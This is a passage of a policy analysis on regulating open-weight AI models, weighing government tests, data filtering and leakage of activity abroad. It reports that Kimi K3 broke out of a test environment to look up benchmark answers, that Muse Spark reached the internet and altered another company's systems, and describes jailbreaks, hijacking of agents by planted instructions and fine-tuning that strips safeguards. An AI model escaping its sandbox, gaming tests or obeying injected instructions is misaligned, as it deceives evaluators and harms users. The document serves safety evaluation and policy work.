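The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, and some of its indicators reflect this. Companies gain credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence and for answering the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the grades rest largely on public material and that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. Those four companies also have the lowest scores. Careless companies may be less willing to answer, but a company that tests thoroughly and publishes little would also score badly.

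### Government tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

Testing the models themselves avoids this problem. In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing center, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common "jailbreak", a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

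CAISI also tested the models as agents by planting malicious instructions in the material they handled. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login details.

The jailbreak result is better evidence of how careful DeepSeek is than of how dangerous its models are, because an attacker could train the safeguards out of even a model that resisted every jailbreak. The hijacking result matters more in practice because it concerns honest users. A company whose agent reads a web page containing malicious instructions wants the safeguards to work.

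CAISI has an interest in the outcome. It is part of the Commerce Department, and its mission includes advancing American leadership in AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI also chose the tests, one of which measured how often models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. American companies may have trained their models against this jailbreak because it was well known, so another technique might have produced a smaller gap. Still, a gap between 94% and 8% is hard to explain by a favorable choice of test alone.

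The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped evaluate a newer Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. AISI also works for a government, but Britain has no leading laboratory competing with Moonshot apart from Google's London-based DeepMind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models averaged step 28.5.

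Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the safeguards around the American closed models to measure their full abilities, so the results compare how well the models can hack, not how carefully the companies protect them.

The testers published their findings on July 23, 2026, one week after Kimi K3 became available online and up to four days before Moonshot released the weights. When a laboratory offers a model as a service before releasing its weights, other governments have a short time to examine it, although neither government had the power to delay this release.

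### What Chinese laboratories test themselves

Chinese laboratories publish some safety tests. DeepSeek included one with its paper on the R1 model, published in *Nature* in September 2025. The company rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated it higher with the filters from DeepSeek's online service. People who download R1 don't get those filters and have to install their own if they want any. DeepSeek had an interest in a good result, though it claimed only moderate safety for the model itself.

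In July 2025, the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models for a wider range of dangers. The tests covered seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication, and the laboratory concluded that no model had crossed its "red lines". The laboratory also builds models, so it benefits from reassuring results. Its work still shows that Chinese researchers can run such tests, whether or not companies use them.

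In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments that covered testing. These companies appear to have published few test results since then, judging by the failing grades for risk assessment.

### The hacking data that Moonshot removed

Moonshot took the unusual precaution of removing material about cyberattacks from the training data and later training exercises for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping the model's general coding skills. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

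Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. It also moved Kimi K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's rival open model to below it, which fits the stated aim of not extending the frontier. But the removal took away fewer than ten of the 57 percentage points that the full upgrade from Kimi K3 would have added to the success rate. Most of the skills needed for hacking are also needed to write and debug complex software, so a developer can remove only part of a model's hacking ability without making it worse at coding.

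Outside testing confirms that much of the hacking ability remains. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks. Claude Mythos 5 was one of two Anthropic models that went offline worldwide in June after the American export order. Less than five months later, anyone could download a model that hacked about as well on these tests, although neither model could complete AISI's hardest network.

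Moonshot had reasons to want to look responsible. The White House accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. China's draft rules against exporting AI technology for generating malware probably did not prompt the removal. The ministries proposed them only a week before the model's launch, and Moonshot must already have chosen its training data by then. Whatever its motive, a developer in a supposedly careless jurisdiction gave up some test performance that it could have advertised.

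The effect of removing training data may also last longer than that of training a model to refuse. A user can quickly undo refusal training, but has to find and supply missing knowledge. This is a modest obstacle for hacking, because plenty of material is online.

### A divide between countries or between open and closed models

Part of the apparent safety difference between Chinese and American models is a difference between open and closed models. Most leading Chinese laboratories publish their weights, while most leading American ones keep their best models closed. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models fared worst when testers ran them as autonomous agents. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only a few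 months behind the best closed models in ability but far behind them in safety.

A closed American model would be harder to misuse than an open Chinese one even if both laboratories took equal care in training, so it is fairer to compare open-model developers with each other. Meta scored 0.44 points higher than Z.ai in the safety index, which is less than half the difference between the two national averages. A rule that moved users from Meta's models to Z.ai's would reduce safety somewhat, but much less than one that moved them from Claude to Z.ai's models.

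### Who uses Chinese open models

A foreign model can reach people anywhere, unlike the lead from Mexico's battery recyclers. There is strong evidence that people outside China adopt Chinese models.

CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown nearly elevenfold in about eight months from January 2025. DeepSeek started from a low base, and automated systems often download the same file many times. A late 2025 study by researchers at MIT, Hugging Face and elsewhere found that Chinese models accounted for about 17% of recent downloads on Hugging Face, slightly more than American ones.

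Downloads don't show how much people use a model. In December 2025, OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests on to many different models, published usage figures with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Chinese open models' share of the text passing through the service rose from about 1% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks, and was about 13% over the previous year as a whole. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to compare models, so the share among ordinary users was probably lower.

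Newer Chinese models are also more useful for work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that hardly anyone did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. It reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled in late March 2026. That figure covers open models from all countries, so it is an upper limit on Fireworks' use of Chinese ones.

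Anyone who wants a leading open model has few alternatives to Chinese ones. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten key open models released between January 2025 and August 2026. Nine are Chinese, and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss. Some large American companies have chosen Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer-service agent.

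Popularity matters for harms to honest users, such as hijacked agents, but much less for deliberate misuse, which takes only one copy.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The danger from a foreign open model also depends on how capable it is. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of benchmark scores to find, for each open model, the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

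The lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. Other major open releases since 2024 have mostly been two to six months behind at launch, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (71 days) and DeepSeek-R1 (130 days), so the current gap is not unusual. The true gap is larger because laboratories have stronger unreleased models.

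Other estimates of the lag range up to eight months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measure hacking ability. The eight-month estimate is the American government's, reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

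| Source | Date | What it measures | Open models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch (CAISI's figure) | April 2026 | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | Leading open models | About 4.4 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 |
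| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo | About 6 |

Some of the variation in the reported gap fits the evaluators' interests. CAISI, whose mission is to advance American leadership, reports the widest gap, and Mozilla, which promotes open software, reports one of the narrowest. But CAISI also tested an older model in April and uses some private benchmarks, which developers cannot prepare for. Chinese models may do better on public tests partly because their developers train with those tests in mind.

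The gap in hacking ability seems wider than the gap in general ability, but it has narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025.

### What the gap means for a rule on American developers

If an American rule had kept every American open model off the internet, the best model anyone could download on December 3 would still have been Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the rule would not have delayed public access to that level of ability. A milder rule that held each American open model back for 30 days of testing would have put Ergo about 205 days behind at its release instead of 175, and most people looking for a powerful open model would not have noticed the difference.

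If foreign models can already be used to do the same harm, a rule that binds only American open developers prevents little misuse, and loosening it adds little danger. Chinese developers took the lead in open models while the United States had no federal testing requirement, which somewhat weakens the argument that safety rules give away that lead.

However, the index measures general ability, and a model can be behind on average but ahead in one dangerous field. For example, if Meta had published Muse Spark in early 2026 despite its chemical and biological abilities, it might have given the public abilities that no foreign open model offered. Testing would show whether the model added a new danger.

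Closed American models, however, are still ahead. If one develops a dangerous ability, the estimates above imply that an open model will have it three to eight months later. During those months, software makers can repair the flaws that the new closed models find. A rule that requires closed developers to test their models and report incidents can help defenders use this time, even if it never applies to a Chinese laboratory.

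Testing would slow American developers, as critics may point out, but it would shorten their lead over Chinese developers by less than the delay. If each new closed model waited an extra month, a three-month lead would shrink to two only if Chinese developers kept their own pace. Chinese laboratories partly train on the answers of American models, so a later American release would delay some of their models too.

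### Whether rules can reach foreign models

A government can try to control foreign weights where people download them, where they run, where businesses use them, or where they cross a border.

Download sites are the easiest target for regulators, and also the easiest to replace. American regulators could order Hugging Face, which is based in New York, to remove a model. But Alibaba runs a similar site called ModelScope, and anyone who has the file can pass it on. Meta shared its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers, but in March 2023 someone leaked it through a file-sharing network. It kept circulating even after Meta asked websites to take copies down.

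Cloud providers are a better target for regulation of the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, which take up 1.5 terabytes when stored at half a byte each. That would fill the memory of 19 Nvidia H100 chips, and running the model requires more. Few people own that many chips, so most users depend on a company to run the model for them. Microsoft and Amazon began offering DeepSeek's R1 within about ten days of its release.

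A law could bar these companies from offering models that haven't passed certain tests, wherever the developer is based. This market-based rule on hosts would treat Kimi and Ergo alike. Regulators could test Kimi without Moonshot's cooperation because its weights are public. They could not make Moonshot fix any problems they found, but they could keep the model off the main commercial services.

Such a rule would not cover people who rent bare servers and load the model themselves. At the rental price of $2 per chip per hour used earlier, 19 chips cost $38 an hour, which a criminal group could easily afford. The rule would also not cover smaller models that run on an ordinary computer, and each year these can do more of the tasks that once required the largest models.

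Business users have assets and reputations to lose, so rules work well on them. The EU's AI Act can already give them a provider's duties, and several American states banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. These measures protect the customers of businesses and the public sector from carelessly made models, but someone planning an attack will ignore them. Rules on apps have a similar limit. Italy's privacy regulator acted to block DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, but Italians could still download the weights.

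The United States also has legal tools for excluding foreign technology. In 2024 the Commerce Department used emergency economic powers to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Those powers don't cover "informational materials", an exception judges relied on when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. It is unclear whether model weights would fall under that exception. Congress avoided the problem in 2024 by passing a law that penalized app stores and hosting companies for carrying TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it. A law on Chinese weights could follow the same design. So far Washington has, in Mozilla's words, "debated a ban and declined it".

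Export controls restrict what leaves a country, so American controls cannot keep a Chinese model file out of the United States. Khawam argues that they can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints. The clearest chokepoint is the supply of advanced chips, where the November 2026 rule on overseas data centers may already be delaying some Chinese models.

China could stop the flow of its open models more effectively than any importing country, because it can prevent their publication. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) notes that start-ups and research institutions around the world have come to depend on these models. It concludes from the proposed export controls that Beijing is not cutting off the supply but wants others to know that it can. If Beijing stopped the release of weights, that would reduce leakage more than any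 American regulation of hosting sites could, though its reasons might have little to do with safety.

### The objection in "The Open-Weight Paradox"

Controls on foreign models could also backfire. As mentioned at the start, Gomes argues that restricting open models can reduce safety by moving activity out of sight. Gomes expects less activity to move if the government also offers supervised alternatives, such as subsidized access to monitored cloud services, but would prefer to leave weights open and build controls into the chips that run them.

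The argument is especially strong for poorer countries. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centers in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips AI needs. For most other countries, open weights are the most realistic way to adapt a capable model to local needs without sending data abroad. If the US or EU restricted open weights, these countries would depend more on foreign companies, and many would choose whichever supplier still published its weights.

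Gomes also argues that restricting weights doesn't address an important weakness. In a 2024 experiment, researchers removed the safeguards from OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, using the company's own fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20. Closed models are vulnerable too if their developers let customers retrain them. The difference between open and closed models is smaller as a result, but it remains, because a company can inspect and reject training examples or close the account afterward, which nobody can do with downloaded weights.

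How much a restriction reduces visibility into how people use models depends on what they used before. If someone runs an American open model on a private computer, their use is already unobserved and remains so if they switch to a Chinese one. Visibility falls when a rule pushes people from a supervised service to a downloaded model, as the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models could have done. A filing duty doesn't take any model away from users, and testing leads them to look elsewhere only if it keeps a model off the market for long enough.

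The proposed chip controls also have problems. Gomes wants chips to keep a signed record of large training runs and to lose some capability if they fail to check in regularly with an oversight body. The most capable models would run only on registered machines, to prevent unauthorized copying. This requirement is hard to reconcile with open weights, which anyone may copy. Gomes acknowledges that chips already in use would remain outside the system for years. Chinese-made chips would also remain outside it unless China agreed to join.

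## What filing and testing add to the safety of open models

A rule that sends some activity abroad can still be worth having if it prevents enough harm where it applies. Requirements to file documents and test models prevent harm only indirectly, because someone has to act on a document or test result before it makes anyone safer.

### How a filing duty could reduce harm

Safety documents can expose weak practice. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its most advanced open models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, which didn't promise one. Outsiders could not tell whether Meta had kept the assessment private or skipped it. A duty to publish a summary would have settled the question. But publicity influences developers mainly through customers, investors and journalists, and it won't deter someone who downloads a free model to misuse it.

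Filing also gives governments documents to question developers about. The EU's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Companies that run models on their own servers have records of what happened there, but the developer of an open model usually has no records of what happens when others run it, so a government learns most from what that developer wrote before release.

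Governments can also punish companies for false statements in required filings. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, and the EU can fine providers that give it misleading information. A company with no duty to file can avoid such penalties by saying nothing. California also protects employees who report serious risks, which makes a false report more likely to be exposed. The threat is still mild because California's fines are small.

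### How a testing duty could reduce harm

A bad test result could lead a developer to delay a release, keep the weights closed or retrain the model without the dangerous material. It could also warn defenders. If a model is good at exploiting a certain kind of software flaw, software makers can look for that flaw before attackers get the model. A few weeks' notice helps much less in biology, where a new vaccine takes months at best.

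Testing an open model helps those who use it with its safeguards in place. Critics object that testing is pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards afterward. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that the safeguards of closed models can be removed too, and that ordinary use of any AI model carries foreseeable risks. The point about ordinary use is stronger, because a company that uses an open model to run its software has no reason to remove the safeguards, and it benefits if a test has caught the model's tendency to access other people's systems without permission.

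MacCarthy's example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a cybersecurity test, it reached the internet because an outside testing company had misconfigured the test environment, and it altered another company's systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, which would not make it behave better.

MacCarthy concedes that reviews do little to prevent deliberate misuse unless the government can ban models that fail. The test has to measure what the model can do without its safeguards, as well as how often it refuses harmful requests.

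### Why open models need testing before release

Suppose a flaw in a model causes $1 million of harm a month. If the developer of a closed model fixes it for everyone after one month, the flaw costs $1 million. If the model is open and people keep using the original file for two years, the flaw costs $24 million. Finding it before release is therefore worth up to 24 times as much for the open model. The ratio would be lower for accidents, because many honest users would install a corrected version, but people who want to exploit the flaw would keep the original file.

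Waiting also leaves more options, because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can never take them back, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, wrote the framework with the developer Z.ai. It describes how Z.ai released its model GLM-5.3 in stages because of the risk of misuse. Selected security partners evaluated the model first, then more users got access through Z.ai's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is partly Z.ai's account of its own conduct, and it mentions no law that required the stages.

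By the same reasoning, an early filing is more useful than a late one. California lets a developer publish its transparency report on the day of release, which is too late to influence the release of an open model. The EU's duty to notify the Commission about a model that passes the compute threshold can apply while the model is still in training. But the extra time helps only if someone can use it, and the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

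### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one dangerous (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

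The team trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. It then trained one version further in biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions. OpenAI did not publish these altered models.

The researchers compared them with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also compared the biology version with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

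| Tests | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one, worse on three | Usually the best, often by a small margin |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 |
| Hacking puzzles and simulated networks | Never better | Not compared |

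None of the models, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The version trained for hacking failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, and more training on hacking did little to fix these problems.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The findings contributed to the decision to publish.

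The comparison with other open models probably makes gpt-oss look worse than it was, because the team didn't give those models the same malicious training. Other weaknesses tend to make it look safer than it was. The training sets were small and the tools simple, so a determined attacker might have made the model more capable. Most of the tests also used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. OpenAI was also judging its own product, and its comparison with o3 is reassuring only if the company had rated o3 correctly.

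The experiment is good evidence that a developer can run a serious worst-case test before an open release. It is weaker evidence that testing makes releases safer, because the results supported a release that OpenAI was already preparing. Meta provides a better example of a test result stopping an open release. In early 2026, it kept Muse Spark closed after the model crossed the company's own danger threshold.

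The EU's testing duty probably would not have applied to gpt-oss. OpenAI said the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours to train. At the chip speed assumed earlier, that comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also try to keep an open model from learning the dangerous material. OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss by cutting several biology-related data sets roughly in half. The cut made no substantial difference. When Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a closed OpenAI model trained without the cut, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as expected from its general ability.

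O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that more thorough filtering worked much better. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. To filter the data, a program first searched every document for terms from a list, and a small AI model then examined the documents that contained at least two of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the AI model and removed every document with at least two listed terms, which was 8.4% of the main training set.

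The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge. On one of two tests of knowledge related to biological threats, they did no better than chance. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, the filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

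O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much training in absolute terms, and that anyone equipped to do some of it could do more. They expect good data to be harder to get. The data set and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make and covered only fairly harmless material.

Filtering has other limits. The models in the study were small and not competitive with others of their size. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user or a search tool supplies, and no defense in the study withstood retraining combined with supplied information. Filtering seems to work for specialized facts but not for general behavior such as toxic language, and it is hard to apply to hacking, as Moonshot found with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

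Follow-up studies in 2026 disagree about how durable the protection is. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and word pieces instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, handled medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both methods became more effective as models grew, which is encouraging, but the leading open models are hundreds of times larger than any in the study.

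Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found less reason for optimism. They studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, and left viral proteins out of the training data. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. But further training on the missing proteins, which took modest resources, restored the lost ability. Maiwald and colleagues believe that someone with suitable data could also undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* with few resources.

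*DETER* (2026) examines whether developers can use the excluded material during training, instead of discarding it, to make a model harder to retrain on the same subject later.

Filtering training data seems likely to stop casual misuse, but not misuse by a capable group that already has the data it needs. A duty to test the finished model comes too late to encourage filtering, because a developer who learns then that the data needed filtering would have to pay for the training run again. A duty to file a plan before training would be better timed. However, lawmakers would have trouble prescribing a method, since *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists both data filtering and realistic testing for tampering among the field's unsolved problems.

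### Whether a legal duty has changed a release

There appears to be no publicly documented case since 2025 of a legally required filing or test changing the release of any model, open or closed. The closest examples involved closed models and were, at least formally, voluntary.

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a limited launch in June 2026. McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026) cites a report that chief executive Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer." *OpenAI delays public launch of GPT-5.6 amid US government vetting* (The News International, 2026) says the first users were a small group of partners whose details OpenAI had shared with the authorities. Nobody could control access to an open model this way once its weights were public.

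In September OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorized behavior.

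The lack of known cases in which a legally required filing or test changed a model is weak evidence that such duties do nothing. The EU has been able to enforce its rules for only four months, and a company that changed a model to satisfy a regulator might not announce it. China's security assessments may well have changed some models before launch, but the authorities publish which services have registered without saying what they made companies change.

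The voluntary cases suggest that testing can change a release. They also suggest that a law would add little for developers who already test and act on the results, so its main benefit would have to come from those who don't. But a careless developer can run an easy test and pass it, so whether the law works for such companies depends heavily on outside evaluators or a regulator able to check the work.

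### Tracking in Android apps after GDPR

Data protection is a cautionary example for rules that rely on companies to document and correct their own behavior. *Before and after GDPR* compared 958,270 Android apps from Google's British store in 2017 with 1,000,750 from early 2020, when the EU's data protection law still applied in Britain. The researchers searched each app's code for the web addresses of companies that track people across different apps and websites.

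| Measure | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking companies in the median app | 5 | 5 |
| Tracking addresses in the median app | 9 | 11 |
| Apps with more than ten tracking companies | 15.3% | 15.8% |
| Apps with no tracking addresses | 11.6% | 8.6% |

Only about a third of the 2017 apps were still in the store in 2020, so most of the later apps were not old ones that nobody had updated. Other research on a sample of the 2020 apps found that about 70% sent data to tracking companies as soon as someone first opened them, and that fewer than 10% asked for the consent the law required.

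The researchers don't claim that GDPR had no effect, because they had no comparison group and tracking might have grown faster without the law. An address in an app's code also does not prove that the app sends data there. But the results fit those for websites, which cut their outside vendors when the law took effect and had restored them by the end of the year. GDPR probably discouraged some developers from launching apps, but it produced no visible drop in tracking.

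Weak enforcement is a likely reason. Most tracking without consent was already illegal under a 2009 directive, but regulators had small budgets to supervise an enormous number of apps. AI regulators have fewer developers to supervise, since at most a few dozen can afford to train models above the thresholds. Even a staff of 36 could read every filing, though testing every model thoroughly would be much harder.

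### Medical devices and the cost of waiting

Testing a product before it is sold gives people better information about it but delays their access to it. The economists Matthew Grennan and Robert Town weighed these effects in a 2020 study of coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold narrowed arteries open. During the period they studied, manufacturers could sell a stent in the EU after showing that it was safe and performed as intended. The United States also required clinical trials showing that it was effective in patients. European doctors therefore had more stents to choose from, and got them sooner, but knew less about them.

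Grennan and Town estimated a model in which doctors learn about a stent's quality from trials and experience. Longer trials reduce the risk of choosing a bad stent, but they delay good ones and discourage some manufacturers from entering the market. In their estimates, the American requirements were close to the best balance, and Europe would have gained from more testing. A strict evaluation mandate can therefore be worth the delay, even for products that save lives.

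The result doesn't apply directly to open models. Doctors stop using a stent when they learn it is dangerous, but criminals may want a model more for that reason. Information about misuse is therefore valuable mainly if it changes the release itself. Speed also matters more, because an open model may be overtaken within months, and a year-long trial would leave little of its useful life. But a short test before release is more valuable for an open model than for a device, because nobody can withdraw published weights, whereas doctors can switch to another stent if one proves dangerous.

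### Marginal risk

The benefit of any test also depends on what people can already do without the new model. Marginal risk is the harm an open model adds beyond what is possible with existing tools, such as textbooks, search engines and public models. Withholding a model prevents crime only if the model would give criminals help they cannot already get.

For deliberate misuse, the expected benefit of testing one model is roughly

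B = m × t × q × a

The expected benefit of testing a model before release is m × t × q × a, where m is the harm the model would add each month and t is the number of months before someone else publishes an equally dangerous one. The chance that the test detects the danger is q, and a is the chance that the developer or a regulator then stops the release. Suppose a model would add $10 million of harm a month and a foreign competitor will match it in four months. If the test has an 80% chance of detecting the danger and a detection has a 50% chance of stopping the release, the expected benefit is $16 million. If a foreign open model already allows the same harm, m and the expected benefit are both zero, however good the test is.

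This limit is weaker for accidents. A company harmed by a flaw in the model it adopted could have chosen a better one, even if other flawed models were available. A test that helps companies choose safer models is therefore useful regardless of what criminals can download.

Comparing each model only with what is already public can let danger build up through small increases. Suppose every open release is 5% more dangerous than the one before. Each developer could truthfully say that its model added little, but after 15 releases the danger would have doubled. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also considering a model's absolute risk. California's law partly guards against it, because developers cannot excuse a model's dangerous output by pointing to another AI model that would produce the same thing.

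Tse and colleagues would match the amount of evaluation to a model's marginal risk. An open model that surpassed the best closed ones would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one far behind them would need only a simplified evaluation. Most open models trail the best closed ones by several months and would not need the most intensive evaluation and audit. But a developer can't know a model's marginal risk without measuring it, particularly in a field where the model might be unusually strong. A cheap first test could compare the model with the best ones already available, and only a model that did noticeably better in a dangerous field would need the expensive worst-case testing that OpenAI gave gpt-oss.

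## When the rules raise or lower safety overall

A rule can make the developers who obey it more careful but still increase total harm if enough activity moves to places where it does more damage. Four numbers determine which effect is larger.

### A break-even formula

Let the harm from the regulated developers' models equal 1 before the rule. The rule then makes a share e of their activity disappear and cuts the harm from the rest by a proportion s, which leaves (1 − e)(1 − s) at home. A share L of the lost activity reappears elsewhere (the leakage), and each unit of it does k times as much harm as the original. Total harm therefore falls if

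(1 − e)(1 − s) + e × L × k < 1

Moving the first term to the right and dividing by e gives the break-even condition:

L × k < 1 + s(1 − e)/e

The 1 on the right is the harm that disappeared from home with the lost activity. The second term is the improvement among the developers who stayed, for each unit of activity lost. Two cases with invented inputs show how much the result can vary:

| | Few leave, and the rule works well | Many leave, and the rule does little |
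|---|---|---|
| Activity lost (e) | 10% | 33% |
| Cut in harm among the rest (s) | 20% | 5% |
| Break-even value of L × k | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Change in total harm if L is 80% and k is 2 | −12% | +16% |

In the first case, even if all the lost activity reappeared abroad, it would have to be almost three times as harmful as before to cancel the benefit. In the second, it would have to be only about 10% more harmful.

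The condition also shows how well a rule has to work. Harm falls if s is greater than e(L × k − 1)/(1 − e). Suppose L × k is 3, which is pessimistic. If 1% of activity leaves, the rule has to cut harm from the activity that stays by about 2%, but if 33% leaves, it has to cut that harm by more than 98%. A lawmaker who doesn't know how well a rule will work should therefore worry first about how much activity it will drive out.

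The share e should measure harm, or at least use, rather than the number of developers. A third of the apps on Google Play disappeared around the start of GDPR, but they accounted for only 3.3% of usage. Setting e to 3.3% in the second case raises the break-even point from 1.1 to about 2.5.

### Which inputs the evidence can bound

The evidence is strongest for e. No open-model developer is known to have left California or the EU because of an AI safety law, so e is probably small for the laws now in force. However, the record is too short to rule out a gradual move elsewhere.

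L is normally between 0 and 1, but none of the older cases produced a reliable percentage. For AI, a researcher would also have to subtract the users who would have switched to foreign models even without a safety rule, such as DoorDash and Lindy. Fortune (2026) reports that DoorDash, the delivery company, plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and move routine analysis to Chinese open models because they are much cheaper. Frank's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* reports that Lindy, an AI assistant, replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with a DeepSeek model to save money.

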